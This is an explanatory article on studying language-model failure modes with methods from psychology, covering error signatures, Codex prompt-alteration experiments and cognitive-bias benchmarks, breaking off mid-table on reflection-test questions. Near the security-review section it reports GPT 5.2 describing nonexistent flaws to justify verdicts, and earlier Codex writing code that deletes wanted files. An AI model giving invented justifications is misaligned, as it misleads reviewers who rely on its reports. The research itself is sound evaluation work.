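# Characterizing how AI systems fail, using tests derived from psychology

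## Why count kinds of error, and what psychology offers

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by reporting its accuracy, the percentage of test questions it answers correctly. Accuracy measures how often the system is wrong, but not which kinds of mistake it makes or on which inputs. A separate body of research addresses those questions. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, this research takes many of its methods from psychology, because psychologists have long treated people's mistakes as evidence about how people think.

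Suppose two systems each score 80% on the same test of 100 questions. Twenty of the questions contain a negation, such as "Which of these countries does not border France?" System A's wrong answers are scattered at random over the test, while System B gets every negated question wrong and all the others right.

The two systems would perform very differently in use. If half of users' questions contain a negation, System A still answers about 80% correctly, while System B drops to 50%. (In general, System B's accuracy is 1 − p, where p is the share of negated questions.) If System A's errors are independent from one attempt to the next and a user asks each question three times, the right answer comes up at least twice with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so a majority vote raises accuracy to about 90%. The same vote doesn't help System B, which repeats its mistakes. But System B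 is easy to work around once someone has noticed the pattern, because a person can answer the negated questions and leave the rest to the system.

System B has a *failure mode*, a kind of error that recurs across different inputs and that one can describe without listing the individual cases. For System A no description is shorter than the list of the 20 questions it missed. (Whether two systems miss the same questions is a further matter, for which researchers use a statistic, Cohen's kappa.)

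### Why a table of errors is not enough for free text

Engineers who build classifiers already sort errors by kind using a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each class the system can predict. For a program that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, the matrix has nine cells, six of which are errors. If the cell for "fox, labelled as dog" holds 40 cases and the cell for "fox, labelled as cat" holds 2, the program mistakes foxes for dogs far more often than for cats. With k classes there are k(k − 1) possible kinds of error, and every wrong answer falls into one of them.

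This works only because the list of possible answers was fixed in advance. No such list exists for *open-ended output*, the free responses a model produces when it writes summaries or programs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of just 20 tokens. A confusion matrix would need a column for each, and nearly all the columns would stay empty. Jones and Steinhardt (2022) argue in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* that, for models that write code, the set of possible programs is so large that the rate of any specific program means little. The same mistake can also take different forms. One program may delete a user's files with a single shell command and another with a loop that removes them one by one, and a count of exact outputs would treat these as unrelated.

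An error count also gives every failure the same weight. Jones and Steinhardt compare code that does not compile, which gives the programmer an error message and a chance to try again, with code that deletes every file in her home directory. If two coding assistants each failed on 5% of tasks, a ranking by accuracy would put them level even if one always failed harmlessly and the other sometimes deleted files. Jones and Steinhardt showed that such destructive failures are possible by getting Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, to produce file-deleting code.

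### Errors as evidence about people

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, who also give varied answers and whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic way human judgment departs from a rational standard. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made the idea famous, argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people estimate probabilities and quantities with heuristics, mental shortcuts that lead to predictable errors.

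In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They first asked some people whether the figure was above or below 10%, and others whether it was above or below 65%. The median estimate was 25% in the first group and 45% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring, a failure to adjust far enough from an initial value.

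A single wrong estimate in this experiment would prove almost nothing, because most people do not know the answer. The evidence comes from comparing the two groups. Their estimates were 20 points apart, and ignorance does not explain that gap, because the only planned difference between the groups was a number in the preceding question.

Arithmetic allows a much finer diagnosis. Suppose a pupil writes 42 − 17 = 35 instead of 25. The pupil should borrow in the units column, because 7 is larger than 2, but instead subtracts 2 from 7 and writes 5. The tens column gives 4 − 1 = 3. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will also write 15300 − 9522 = 14222 instead of 5778, but will get 48 − 17 = 31 right, since that problem needs no borrowing. On a worksheet where eight problems in ten need no borrowing, this pupil scores 80% and is in the same position as System B.

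John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, who worked at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, called such faulty steps bugs. Their aim, as Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, put it, was to explain why a student makes a mistake, beyond identifying the mistake. An earlier report from the same group, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, explains how their program did this:

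1. The researchers broke a skill such as subtraction into small procedures: setting out the sum, working through the columns, borrowing, recalling that 9 − 5 = 4.
2. For each correct procedure they wrote faulty versions, two or three on average.
3. The program swapped in the faulty versions, singly and in combination, and worked through the pupil's own problems with them.
4. Any set of faulty versions that reproduced the pupil's answers was a candidate diagnosis.

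In their experience, pupils follow procedures remarkably well, but the procedures are often the wrong ones. Whenever a column came to ten or more, one boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the units digit. For much of a school year, his teacher thought his arithmetic was random. Given a word problem about a family that had driven 2975 miles and had 1828 still to go, the boy correctly saw that he had to add, but answered 3191 (5 + 8 = 13, so he wrote 1; 7 + 2 = 9; 9 + 8 = 17, so he wrote 1; 2 + 1 = 3). The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

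In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) called errors systematic only if some procedure produces them, and distinguished them from slips, in which a person does something unintended. A claim that a pupil had a certain bug had to predict which problems the pupil would get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers, over an entire test. A diagnosis that meets this standard is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, Orey and John Burton (1992) reported in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs that make this kind of diagnosis failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

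A second difficulty is that different bugs can produce the same wrong answer. Brown and colleagues turned this into a training game, BUGGY, in which the computer simulates a pupil with a hidden bug and teachers set it sums. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13, tried 18 + 6 and another similar sum, and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit. By that rule, 7 + 5 makes 12, 1 + 2 makes 3, and the 1 from 17 stays in the tens column, giving 13. The rule gives 51 for 21 + 39, but the computer answered 15. A pupil who simply adds up all the digits would write 13 for the first sum (1 + 7 + 5) and 15 for the last (2 + 1 + 3 + 9). Both rules give the same results on the team's test sums, so those sums gave the team little reason to be confident in the rule they chose.

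The developmental psychologist Robert Siegler chose his questions with this problem in mind. His rule assessment method, introduced in *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976), infers a child's rule from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. The child sees a balance scale with blocks at various distances from the pivot and says whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser summarise the four rules in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*. A child on Rule I looks only at the number of blocks. On Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only when the numbers are equal. On Rule III, the child always considers both, and guesses when one side has more blocks and the other has the greater distance. On Rule IV, the correct rule, the child multiplies the number of blocks by their distance on each side and compares the results.

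Each rule predicts its own pattern:

| Type of problem | Example (left side against right side) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equal | 3 blocks at distance 2; 3 at 2 | right | right | right | right |
| Only number differs | 4 at 2; 3 at 2 | right | right | right | right |
| Only distance differs | 3 at 3; 3 at 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
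| Conflict, side with more blocks falls | 4 at 2; 2 at 3 | right | right | guess | right |
| Conflict, side with more distance falls | 3 at 2; 2 at 4 | wrong | wrong | guess | right |
| Conflict, scale stays level | 3 at 2; 2 at 3 | wrong | wrong | guess | right |
| Expected score, equal numbers of each type | | 50% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

If a guess is right one time in three, children on Rule II and Rule III have the same expected score, but they differ on the problems in the fourth row. A child on Rule II gets all of those problems right, while a child on Rule III gets only a third of them right. A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III therefore gets worse at this type of problem while understanding more about the scale.

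### Carrying the method over to machines

Comparative psychologists have argued over the same issue. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) distinguish success testing, which checks whether an animal or a machine can solve a problem, from signature testing, which looks first for errors, biases and other patterns in how it processes information. They draw this distinction because several different cognitive processes can produce any one behaviour, which they call the many-to-one mapping problem. Success alone is therefore weak evidence about which process was at work.

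*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) is an early example of applying psychological tests to a language model. Binz and Schulz ran experiments from the psychological literature on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. It handled many of the tasks reasonably well, showed some of the biases found in people, and did badly at causal reasoning. In *Probing the psychology of AI models*, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) argued that researchers should use the methods of cognitive psychology as well as performance benchmarks.

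Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues call the whole programme "machine psychology" in their 2024 paper *Machine Psychology*. Developers use conventional benchmarks to compare and improve models. Researchers in machine psychology try to work out which strategies a model follows, so that they can predict how it will behave on new inputs and where it will fail. They study inputs and outputs rather than the network's internal workings, so outsiders can run these experiments on commercial models whose internals the companies keep secret.

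The experiments start from a hypothesis that predicts how the system's behaviour will differ depending on whether it has a certain property. For example, if System B ignores the word "not", it should answer "Which of these countries does not border France?" with a country that does border France. If the real problem were long or unusual sentences, we would have no reason to expect that particular mistake. A wrong answer of the predicted type is an *error signature*, a checkable feature that a hypothesized failure mode would leave in the output. (Taylor and colleagues use "signature" more broadly, for any telling pattern in behaviour.) The digits 14222 are an error signature in subtraction. Error signatures also make open-ended output easier to study, because a researcher can look for one feature in thousands of answers that are otherwise all different.

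A developer who has to decide which of an assistant's errors to fix first, or whether to let it touch a user's files, needs to know the kinds of error it makes as much as a psychologist does. Sartori and Orrù (2023), in *Language models and psychological sciences*, write that someone who builds an assistant needs reliability and an absence of errors, while for someone who uses a language model as a model of human thought, the type of error may be as informative as accuracy. This division looks too neat, because every assistant makes some errors.

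### A humanlike error does not prove a humanlike cause

A model that makes the same mistake as people may not make it for the same reason. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale*, Schapiro and McClelland built a network of simple units with adjustable connections. It moved from Rule I behaviour to Rule II behaviour, and it even reproduced the statistical signs of a sudden jump between stages that other researchers had found in children. Such a network learns by gradually adjusting its connections, and nobody has to write either rule into it. The children's pattern of errors is therefore compatible with both an explicit rule and a quite different mechanism.

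Language models add a complication because their training text may include the classic experiments and discussions of them. A model might give the typical human wrong answer because it uses a similar shortcut, or because it learned from text by people who use that shortcut. It might also give the correct answer because the solution was in its training data. Hagendorff and colleagues cite several studies in which humanlike biases had largely disappeared from the newer models of the time, and suggest better reasoning and leaked test material as possible explanations. Outsiders often cannot determine the cause because they cannot see the training data. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024), a review of this research, lists this among the field's outstanding problems.

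Hagendorff and colleagues recommend the remedy that experimental psychologists use, a good control, meaning a comparison that rules out other explanations of the behaviour. They add that failure is also ambiguous. People who can calculate still make mistakes on easy sums, and a model's wrong answer need not mean that it lacks the ability being tested.

Both points concern *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures the ability or tendency it is meant to measure. For example, the teacher of the boy who answered 3191 took the word problem as a test of whether he could turn a story into a sum. He could do that, and his wrong answer measured his addition instead.

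A description of a failure mode can be useful even when its cause is unknown. Users can act on the fact that System B fails on negated questions without knowing why it does. Brown and colleagues limited their program to separating conceptual errors from careless ones and identifying the bug. They did not try to establish how the pupil had acquired it. The cause matters for predicting behaviour outside the test conditions. Kozzy Voudouris, in an essay for a Cambridge research programme on kinds of intelligence, illustrates this with a cat that the naturalist George Romanes described in the nineteenth century. The cat opened a door by hanging from the handle with one paw, pressing the latch with the other and pushing at the doorpost with her hind legs. If she understood the mechanism, she could probably open a slightly different door. If she was copying people, she would need to see someone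 open the new door first, and if she had learned by trial and error, she would probably fail.

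## Changing the prompt to bring out a predicted error

A researcher who suspects a failure mode can write a request in two versions, one of them altered to provoke the failure, and compare what the model produces. Jones and Steinhardt made this into a procedure for open-ended output, and took their suspicions from research on human biases. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a human bias and turn it into a guess about the model. If irrelevant wording sways people's choices, irrelevant code in a prompt may sway a model that writes programs.
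2. Take ordinary prompts and alter each one in a way that largely preserves its meaning but should bring out the guessed failure.
3. Run the model on both versions and check that accuracy falls on the altered one.
4. Check that the outputs carry the error signature that the guess predicts.

A fall in accuracy shows only that the alteration does harm. A longer or stranger prompt might do harm for any number of reasons, and the check for an error signature is there to pick out one of them. It relies on the *signature rate*, the share of outputs that carry the signature. Some outputs will carry it even when nobody has altered the prompt, so the useful figure is a difference:

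excess signature rate = signature rate on altered prompts − signature rate on original prompts

In one experiment, Codex wrote the line `raise NotImplementedError` in 1.4% of its answers to the original prompts and in 91.7% of its answers to the altered ones. The excess signature rate is 91.7 − 1.4 = 90.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 30.5 points, from 32.9% to 2.4%. The excess can be larger than this drop because Codex already failed two thirds of the original problems, and the alteration also changed how it failed them.

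### Four experiments on code

Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex and CodeGen, a code model from Salesforce. Many of their prompts came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name and arguments, a description in English and a few examples. A program counts as correct if it passes all the problem's tests.

The `raise NotImplementedError` experiment was based on the framing effect. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a deadly disease affecting 600 people. One would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 28% chose the gamble. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same options by how many people would die, 78% chose the gamble.

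The corresponding guess was that a code model bases its answer on irrelevant parts of the prompt. In front of each HumanEval problem, Jones and Steinhardt placed an unrelated function, made up of another problem's description and a single line of code. `raise NotImplementedError`, for example, is a placeholder for code that nobody has written yet. The error signature was the same line, word for word, in the model's answer to the real problem. They tried five lines:

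| Line in the unrelated function | Codex accuracy, original → altered | Codex signature rate, original → altered | Codex excess (points) | CodeGen excess (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 32.9% → 2.4% | 1.4% → 91.7% | 90.3 | 79.3 |
| `pass` | 32.9% → 3.0% | 9.7% → 92.7% | 83.0 | 78.7 |
| `assert False` | 32.9% → 3.3% | 0.0% → 92.7% | 92.7 | 72.5 |
| `return False` | 32.9% → 4.9% | 11.5% → 65.6% | 54.1 | 64.6 |
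| `print("Hello world!")` | 32.9% → 10.6% | 0.0% → 62.2% | 62.2 | 58.2 |

The row for `return False` shows why the subtraction is needed. Many correct programs contain that line, and Codex wrote it in 11.5% of its answers without being prompted to.

For anchoring, Jones and Steinhardt guessed that a model starts from a wrong solution in its prompt and adjusts it too little. They built an "anchor function" from the first few lines of a correct solution, followed by lines that make it wrong. In one version, the added lines loop over the function's arguments and print them. They put the anchor function before the real problem, which had the same correct opening lines, and the model had to finish the program.

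The anchor function lowered Codex's accuracy from 47.2% to 29.9% when the prompt included one correct line, and from 70.2% to 57.4% when it included eight. Depending on the number of correct lines, the loop appeared in 32% to 61% of Codex's solutions and the print statement in 26% to 44%. With no correct lines, however, the effect almost disappeared. Accuracy was 34.1% with the anchor function and 32.9% without it, and the loop appeared in 12.8% of solutions. The tables give the loop's rate only for prompts that contain an anchor, so we can't calculate how much the anchor raised it.

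Codex might have copied the whole anchor function, which would repeat the framing result. Jones and Steinhardt counted such copies separately. When the prompt includes at least one correct line, between 16% and 31% of solutions contain the loop without being plain copies. For instance, when asked to list the elements common to two lists, Codex kept the anchor's loop but filled it with the steps that collect common elements. In 3% to 11% of all outputs, the loop appeared in a program that passed every test, so the loop does not always indicate an error. As a control, they gave the anchor function a different name from the function Codex had to complete, and the results barely changed. A second kind of spoiling line, which joins the arguments as text and returns them, also lowered accuracy and reappeared in the solutions.

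The third experiment drew on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1973 that people wrongly think more English words begin with "r" or "k" than have those letters in third place, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. By analogy, a code model might write a program similar to the one requested but more common in its training data.

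Jones and Steinhardt supposed that programmers usually transform numbers before combining them, for example by squaring several values and then adding the squares. They asked Codex for programs in that order and in the reverse order, such as squaring a sum. They tested 12 cases, pairing each of three ways to combine two numbers with each of four ways to transform one. Accuracy was 50% in the usual order and 17% in the reverse order. Where the reversal led to an error, 75% of the wrong programs correctly solved the usual-order problem. In one, Codex named its function `square_sum` and then squared the inputs before summing them.

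The last experiment draws on attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, a professor asked how likely a job candidate is to get tenure may instead judge how impressive the candidate's talk was. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for simple functions with misleading names, such as a function called `product_plus_2` that adds its inputs. If Codex took the easier route, it would write whatever the name described.

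Codex had solved all these problems when the prompt asked for no particular name. With a conflicting name, its accuracy was 4.4% to 4.6% in all three positions tested. The positions differed much more in the share of programs that matched the name, which accuracy alone would not have shown. That share was 80.0% when the name was in the English description, 70.0% when it was in the code below the description, and 51.7% when it came first. When the name came first, 43.7% of the programs contained some other error, so attribute substitution accounts for little more than half the failures in that condition.

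### GPT-3, and a test with deleted files

Jones and Steinhardt also ran two of the human experiments on GPT-3 almost in their original form. For anchoring, they used 14 of the 15 questions that Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman asked students in 1995, such as how long the Mississippi is in miles. They told GPT-3 that the answer was greater or less than a figure 20% or 50% away from the truth, and compared its estimate with the one it gave without that statement.

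| Distance of the anchor from the true answer | Towards the anchor | Away from the anchor | No change | Gibberish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 28.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 32.1% |

On average, 41% of the outputs were gibberish. The percentages correspond to 28 prompts per row, so 20 estimates in all moved towards the anchor and 6 moved away. This is some evidence of anchoring, but the resemblance to people is weaker than it looks from the counts. When GPT-3 changed its estimate, it repeated the anchor 67% of the time, whereas a person who adjusts too little stops partway. The added sentences were also true, so someone who had guessed 900 miles and then learned that the river is longer than 1000 would be right to raise the estimate.

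The replication of the disease problem used far more prompts (704). Jones and Steinhardt varied the number of people affected and the chance of success, and switched the order and labels of the options so that a preference for "Option A" would not be mistaken for a framing effect. When the chance of saving everyone was below one half, as in the original study, GPT-3 chose the gamble in 11.3% of cases when the options were worded as lives saved and in 60.0% when they were worded as deaths. This 49-point gap is close to the 50-point gap Tversky and Kahneman found in people. At higher chances, GPT-3 mostly gambled under both wordings (84.4% and 93.8%). Jones and Steinhardt suspect that people would too, but they did not test people.

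"Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases" ends with an experiment on harmful errors. It prompts Codex to write a program that deletes only the files that use every software package on a list. If Codex simplifies the condition, the program might delete files that use any one of the packages, or files that use the first. Either mistake would delete files the user wanted to keep. With one or two packages on the list, 90% of the programs were correct. With three or more, at least 80% wrongly deleted files, and the longer the list, the more often Codex checked only the first package.

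This experiment shows that the method is useful in practice, since a guess about simplification led to the discovery of a dangerous error before any user had met it. The sudden change at three packages is less informative because the prompt's wording changed at the same point, from "both" for two packages to "all of" for three or more. When Jones and Steinhardt put the request as a description under the function's name, Codex still often deleted files wrongly, but it produced many more harmless failures, such as endless lists of imports.

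### What else could explain the results

OpenAI trained Codex and GPT-3 to continue a document in a probable way, and changing the prompt can change which continuation is probable. If one function in a file on GitHub contains only a placeholder, the next may well contain only a placeholder too. Jones and Steinhardt accept this and add that programs on GitHub may match their names more often than their descriptions. Likely text can therefore differ from useful text. They argue that the experiments still bring out a specific kind of error, whichever behaviour one regards as correct.

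This reply is good enough for users, because a person who wanted a working function got a placeholder. It is weaker as an explanation of the error, because the earlier function is irrelevant to the programming problem but may be quite relevant to predicting the rest of the file. The best evidence that Codex went beyond sensible prediction is that it copied `return False` even when the problem explicitly required a return value other than true or false. The misleading names raise a similar doubt. A request for a function that adds its inputs but is called `product_plus_2` contradicts itself, and a careful programmer would ask the client about it.

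The availability experiment has a larger gap, because Jones and Steinhardt assumed that squaring before adding is more common on GitHub than the reverse without counting either. Their conjecture is plausible, since programmers often calculate variances and distances. But Codex would make the same errors if nested instructions such as "square the sum" were harder for it to follow. Distinguishing between these explanations would require frequencies from the training data.

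The sample was also only 12 cases, so 50% is six programs and 17% is two. If those two were among the original six, the 75% figure means three programs out of four. Jones and Steinhardt checked whether their wording, which gave Codex an instruction ("Write a function that ..."), caused the result. When they instead put a description under the function's name, which is closer to ordinary code on GitHub, only 27.2% of the errors were programs that used the usual order when the prompt called for the reverse. No error went the other way, so the predicted asymmetry remained but was weaker.

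A last doubt is whether the models' errors resemble the human biases that inspired the tests. Copying a placeholder has little in common with preferring a gamble when the options mention deaths, except that something irrelevant changed the response. Jones and Steinhardt use people as a "reference system", a source of hypotheses to test on a model, so their results don't depend on a close match. They acknowledge that a list of human biases cannot suggest errors that no human makes, and call for methods that characterise a model's errors without a reference system.

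### The same design without right answers

Codex, CodeGen and GPT-3 date from 2020 to 2022, and none of these figures describes a current assistant. But the procedure requires only a model's inputs and outputs, so other researchers have applied versions of it to later models. Most of them test judgments and multiple-choice questions instead of code.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases. They chose the biases by how often publications on management mention them, and wrote a pair of templates for each. In the anchoring pair, a manager has to decide what percentage of a budget to allocate to some purpose. The altered version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. GPT-4o filled in the templates with details from 200 business scenarios, which produced 30,000 tests.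 Malberg and colleagues checked a sample of 300 by hand and found three with flaws that might affect the result.

They found evidence of each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. Later studies have reused the tests, including *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of when in training such biases arise. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) covered fewer biases but more models. It tested 45 models on many variations of 220 decision scenarios and collected over 2.8 million responses. The share of answers consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%.

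A question about what percentage of a marketing budget to allocate has no right answer, so these tests can't measure accuracy. Instead, they compare answers with and without the manipulation. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) makes the error signature one of three answer options. The fully biased option scores 1, an ambiguous one 0.5 and the unbiased one 0. This makes scoring easy, but the test can detect only the errors that the researcher wrote into the options.

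Studies that measure a shift must decide whether its direction matters. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, use a measure from Jacowitz and Kahneman's work, the anchoring index:

anchoring index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The index for Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries in the United Nations is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6. They counted a model as anchored on a question if its index was above 0.4 and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

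The 100 questions were of two kinds. In 60 of them, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, then gave an estimate. In the other 40, an unrelated number came before the question. For example, a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 114 came before a question about the weight of a pelican. Qwen3 was anchored on the fewest questions (22.0%), and the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, on the most (60.5%). GPT-4o was anchored on 27.3%. Unrelated numbers had much less effect on the better models, and Qwen3 reacted to them on only 5% of those questions.

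Huang and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Jones and Steinhardt, who they say mainly measured lost accuracy. This description omits the signature rates that Jones and Steinhardt also measured. Huang and colleagues' own measures are in one way less specific than a signature rate because they take absolute values, so a model whose estimates fall after a high anchor can score as anchored. For the unrelated numbers, they measured how much the answer changed in either direction, so a model with widely scattered answers can reach the threshold even if its consistent shift is small. This may have inflated the scores of the smallest models.

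### Effects that run backwards

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, kept the direction. He took 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered both versions of a test ten times, by choosing an option on a numbered scale. The score is

s = k × (mean answer on altered version − mean answer on control) / (n − 1)

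where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction the bias predicts for people. If the average answer on an 11-point scale moves from option 5 to option 8 and the bias predicts a rise, s is 3/10, or +0.3. If the bias predicts a fall, s is −0.3.

Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Framing reliably shifted them in the opposite direction. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing project) also leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but Kraishan does not treat those reversals as established because there were only five tests per bias. There was no clear availability effect. Ignoring direction, GPT-5.1's average shift was 0.243 without reasoning and 0.299 with it, or about two and a half to three steps on an 11-point scale. A researcher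 who looked only at the size of the shifts would have found plenty of "bias" and could easily have mistaken it for the human kind.

Reversals also appear in a task with right answers. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, changing only the sentences around the code. To test the halo effect, in which one good quality influences how other qualities are judged, they described the programmer as either a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. To test framing, they mentioned either the benefit of recognising safe code or the damage from missing a flaw. To test anchoring, they wrote that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. They also used a second wording for each effect. For anchoring, the second wording was milder and said that the code had passed or not passed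 its security checks.

The measure was the recall gap. Recall is the share of flawed code that a model flags, and the gap is recall after the alarming wording minus recall after the reassuring wording. These are the gaps in percentage points for five of the models on programs in C and C++:

| Model | Halo, security engineer | Framing, benefit or damage | Anchor, explicit verdict | Anchor, passed or not |
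| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 | +20.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 | +21.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 (not significant) | +13.6 | +28.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 | +7.8 |

Framing was the only effect that worked in the expected direction on every model. When the prompt said that an earlier analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE, GPT 5.2 flagged fewer flaws than it did with a neutral prompt. In both Java and Python, the explicit verdict shifted Mistral's answers in the opposite direction from the one expected, while the milder verdict shifted them as expected. Testing only one wording would have wrongly suggested that Mistral has a stable tendency.

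Claude's halo score close to zero is also misleading because the programmer's identity changed the verdict on 27 flawed snippets, in opposite directions that nearly cancelled out. Claude passed 12 of them as safe when the programmer was the security engineer but not when it was the junior developer, and did the reverse for the other 15. An excess signature rate could hide opposite changes too, because it is also a difference between two totals.

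### When a shift is a mistake

A model that flags more code finds more flaws but also raises more false alarms. In Shahriar and colleagues' data, across 48 combinations of model and wording, each extra point of recall came with 0.994 extra points of false alarms. The models became more or less ready to call code vulnerable, but no better or worse at telling flawed code from safe code.

Requiring a fall in accuracy before examining the outputs would have ruled out one of the largest effects in the study. Half the C and C++ snippets were flawed and half were safe, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe code that the model passes. After the explicit anchor, LLaMA 3.3's recall differed by 40.9 points between the two verdicts and its false-alarm rate by 44.6. These differences nearly cancel when accuracy is calculated, leaving a difference of (40.9 − 44.6)/2, or less than 2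 points.

A reviewer who trusts an earlier scan that found a problem will reasonably think a flaw more likely, and will flag more borderline snippets, both safe and flawed. This is a defence of the models' extra false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues reply that even if the scan is a reason to look harder, looking harder at safe code would not turn up flaws, so false alarms should not have increased. This overlooks the borderline cases. The scan results in the experiment were uninformative, but the models had no way to detect that.

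The models' explanations are harder to defend. Naming the security engineer in the prompt led GPT 5.2 to flag nine flawed snippets that it had called safe both with the neutral prompt and with the one naming the junior developer. All nine would count as improvements if only the verdicts were scored, but GPT 5.2 identified the real flaw in two of them and part of it in another two. In the other five, it described a problem that did not exist.

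An experiment can also separate the use of relevant information from bias by varying the stated source of a number. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a design that presents the same anchor both as the output of a random generator and as a figure from a reliable source. A model may be showing good judgment if it moves its estimate towards the anchor when the source is reliable, but not when the number is random.

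*Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) uses pairs of two-option software engineering dilemmas that differ only in a biasing cue, such as a mention of past success. A program in the logic language Prolog confirms that both versions in each pair have the same correct decision. Sensitivity is the share of pairs on which the model's answers differ, so a model that picked options at random would score 50%. In earlier results on these dilemmas, sensitivity ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it.

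### Whether more reasoning helps

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower thought can correct. If that holds for language models, those that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering should be less biased. Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in the two reasoning models they tested. But these were also much larger than most of the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

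Kraishan compared reasoning models with closely related non-reasoning models, or with the same model with its reasoning switched off. The reasoning models were no less biased, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the shifts. However, GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens whether he allowed it 1,024 or 8,192, so the experiment barely tested long deliberation for that model. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring tests, although with so few tests the result falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

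Sovrano and colleagues found that asking the model to reason step by step raised average sensitivity from 12.9% to 16.1%. Telling the model that it was an unbiased software engineer and should avoid cognitive biases lowered it to 8.3%. Adding an instruction to state the relevant engineering practices first, then use them to justify the decision, gave the best results, about 6.3%. They tested small, inexpensive models and do not claim that the figures apply to the most capable ones.

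The instruction did not reduce hindsight bias, and some versions of it made the bias worse. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that a model already given the outcome may produce "best practices" that justify that outcome. When they instead supplied best practices derived from the Prolog programs, sensitivity to hindsight bias fell.

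## Questions whose wrong answers show the shortcut taken

A single question can expose a shortcut if the shortcut leads to one particular wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the two together 120. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the price of the bat 105 cents.

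When told that a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together and that the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents. They subtract 100 from 110, as if the bat cost exactly 100 cents (a case of attribute substitution). A tempting wrong answer that shows which shortcut a person took is called a *lure*. Someone who answers 15 or 60 cents has made a different error, perhaps a slip or a guess. Researchers therefore sort answers into correct, lure and other, instead of just correct and incorrect.

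### From GPT-1 to ChatGPT

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, used 150 new questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. They gave them to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to 455 people. There were 50 questions of each of three types:

| Type | Example | Correct answer | Lure |
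| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. "More than" | The bat and the ball | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| 2. Number series | 2 machines make 2 widgets in 2 minutes. How long do 5 machines need for 5 widgets? | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
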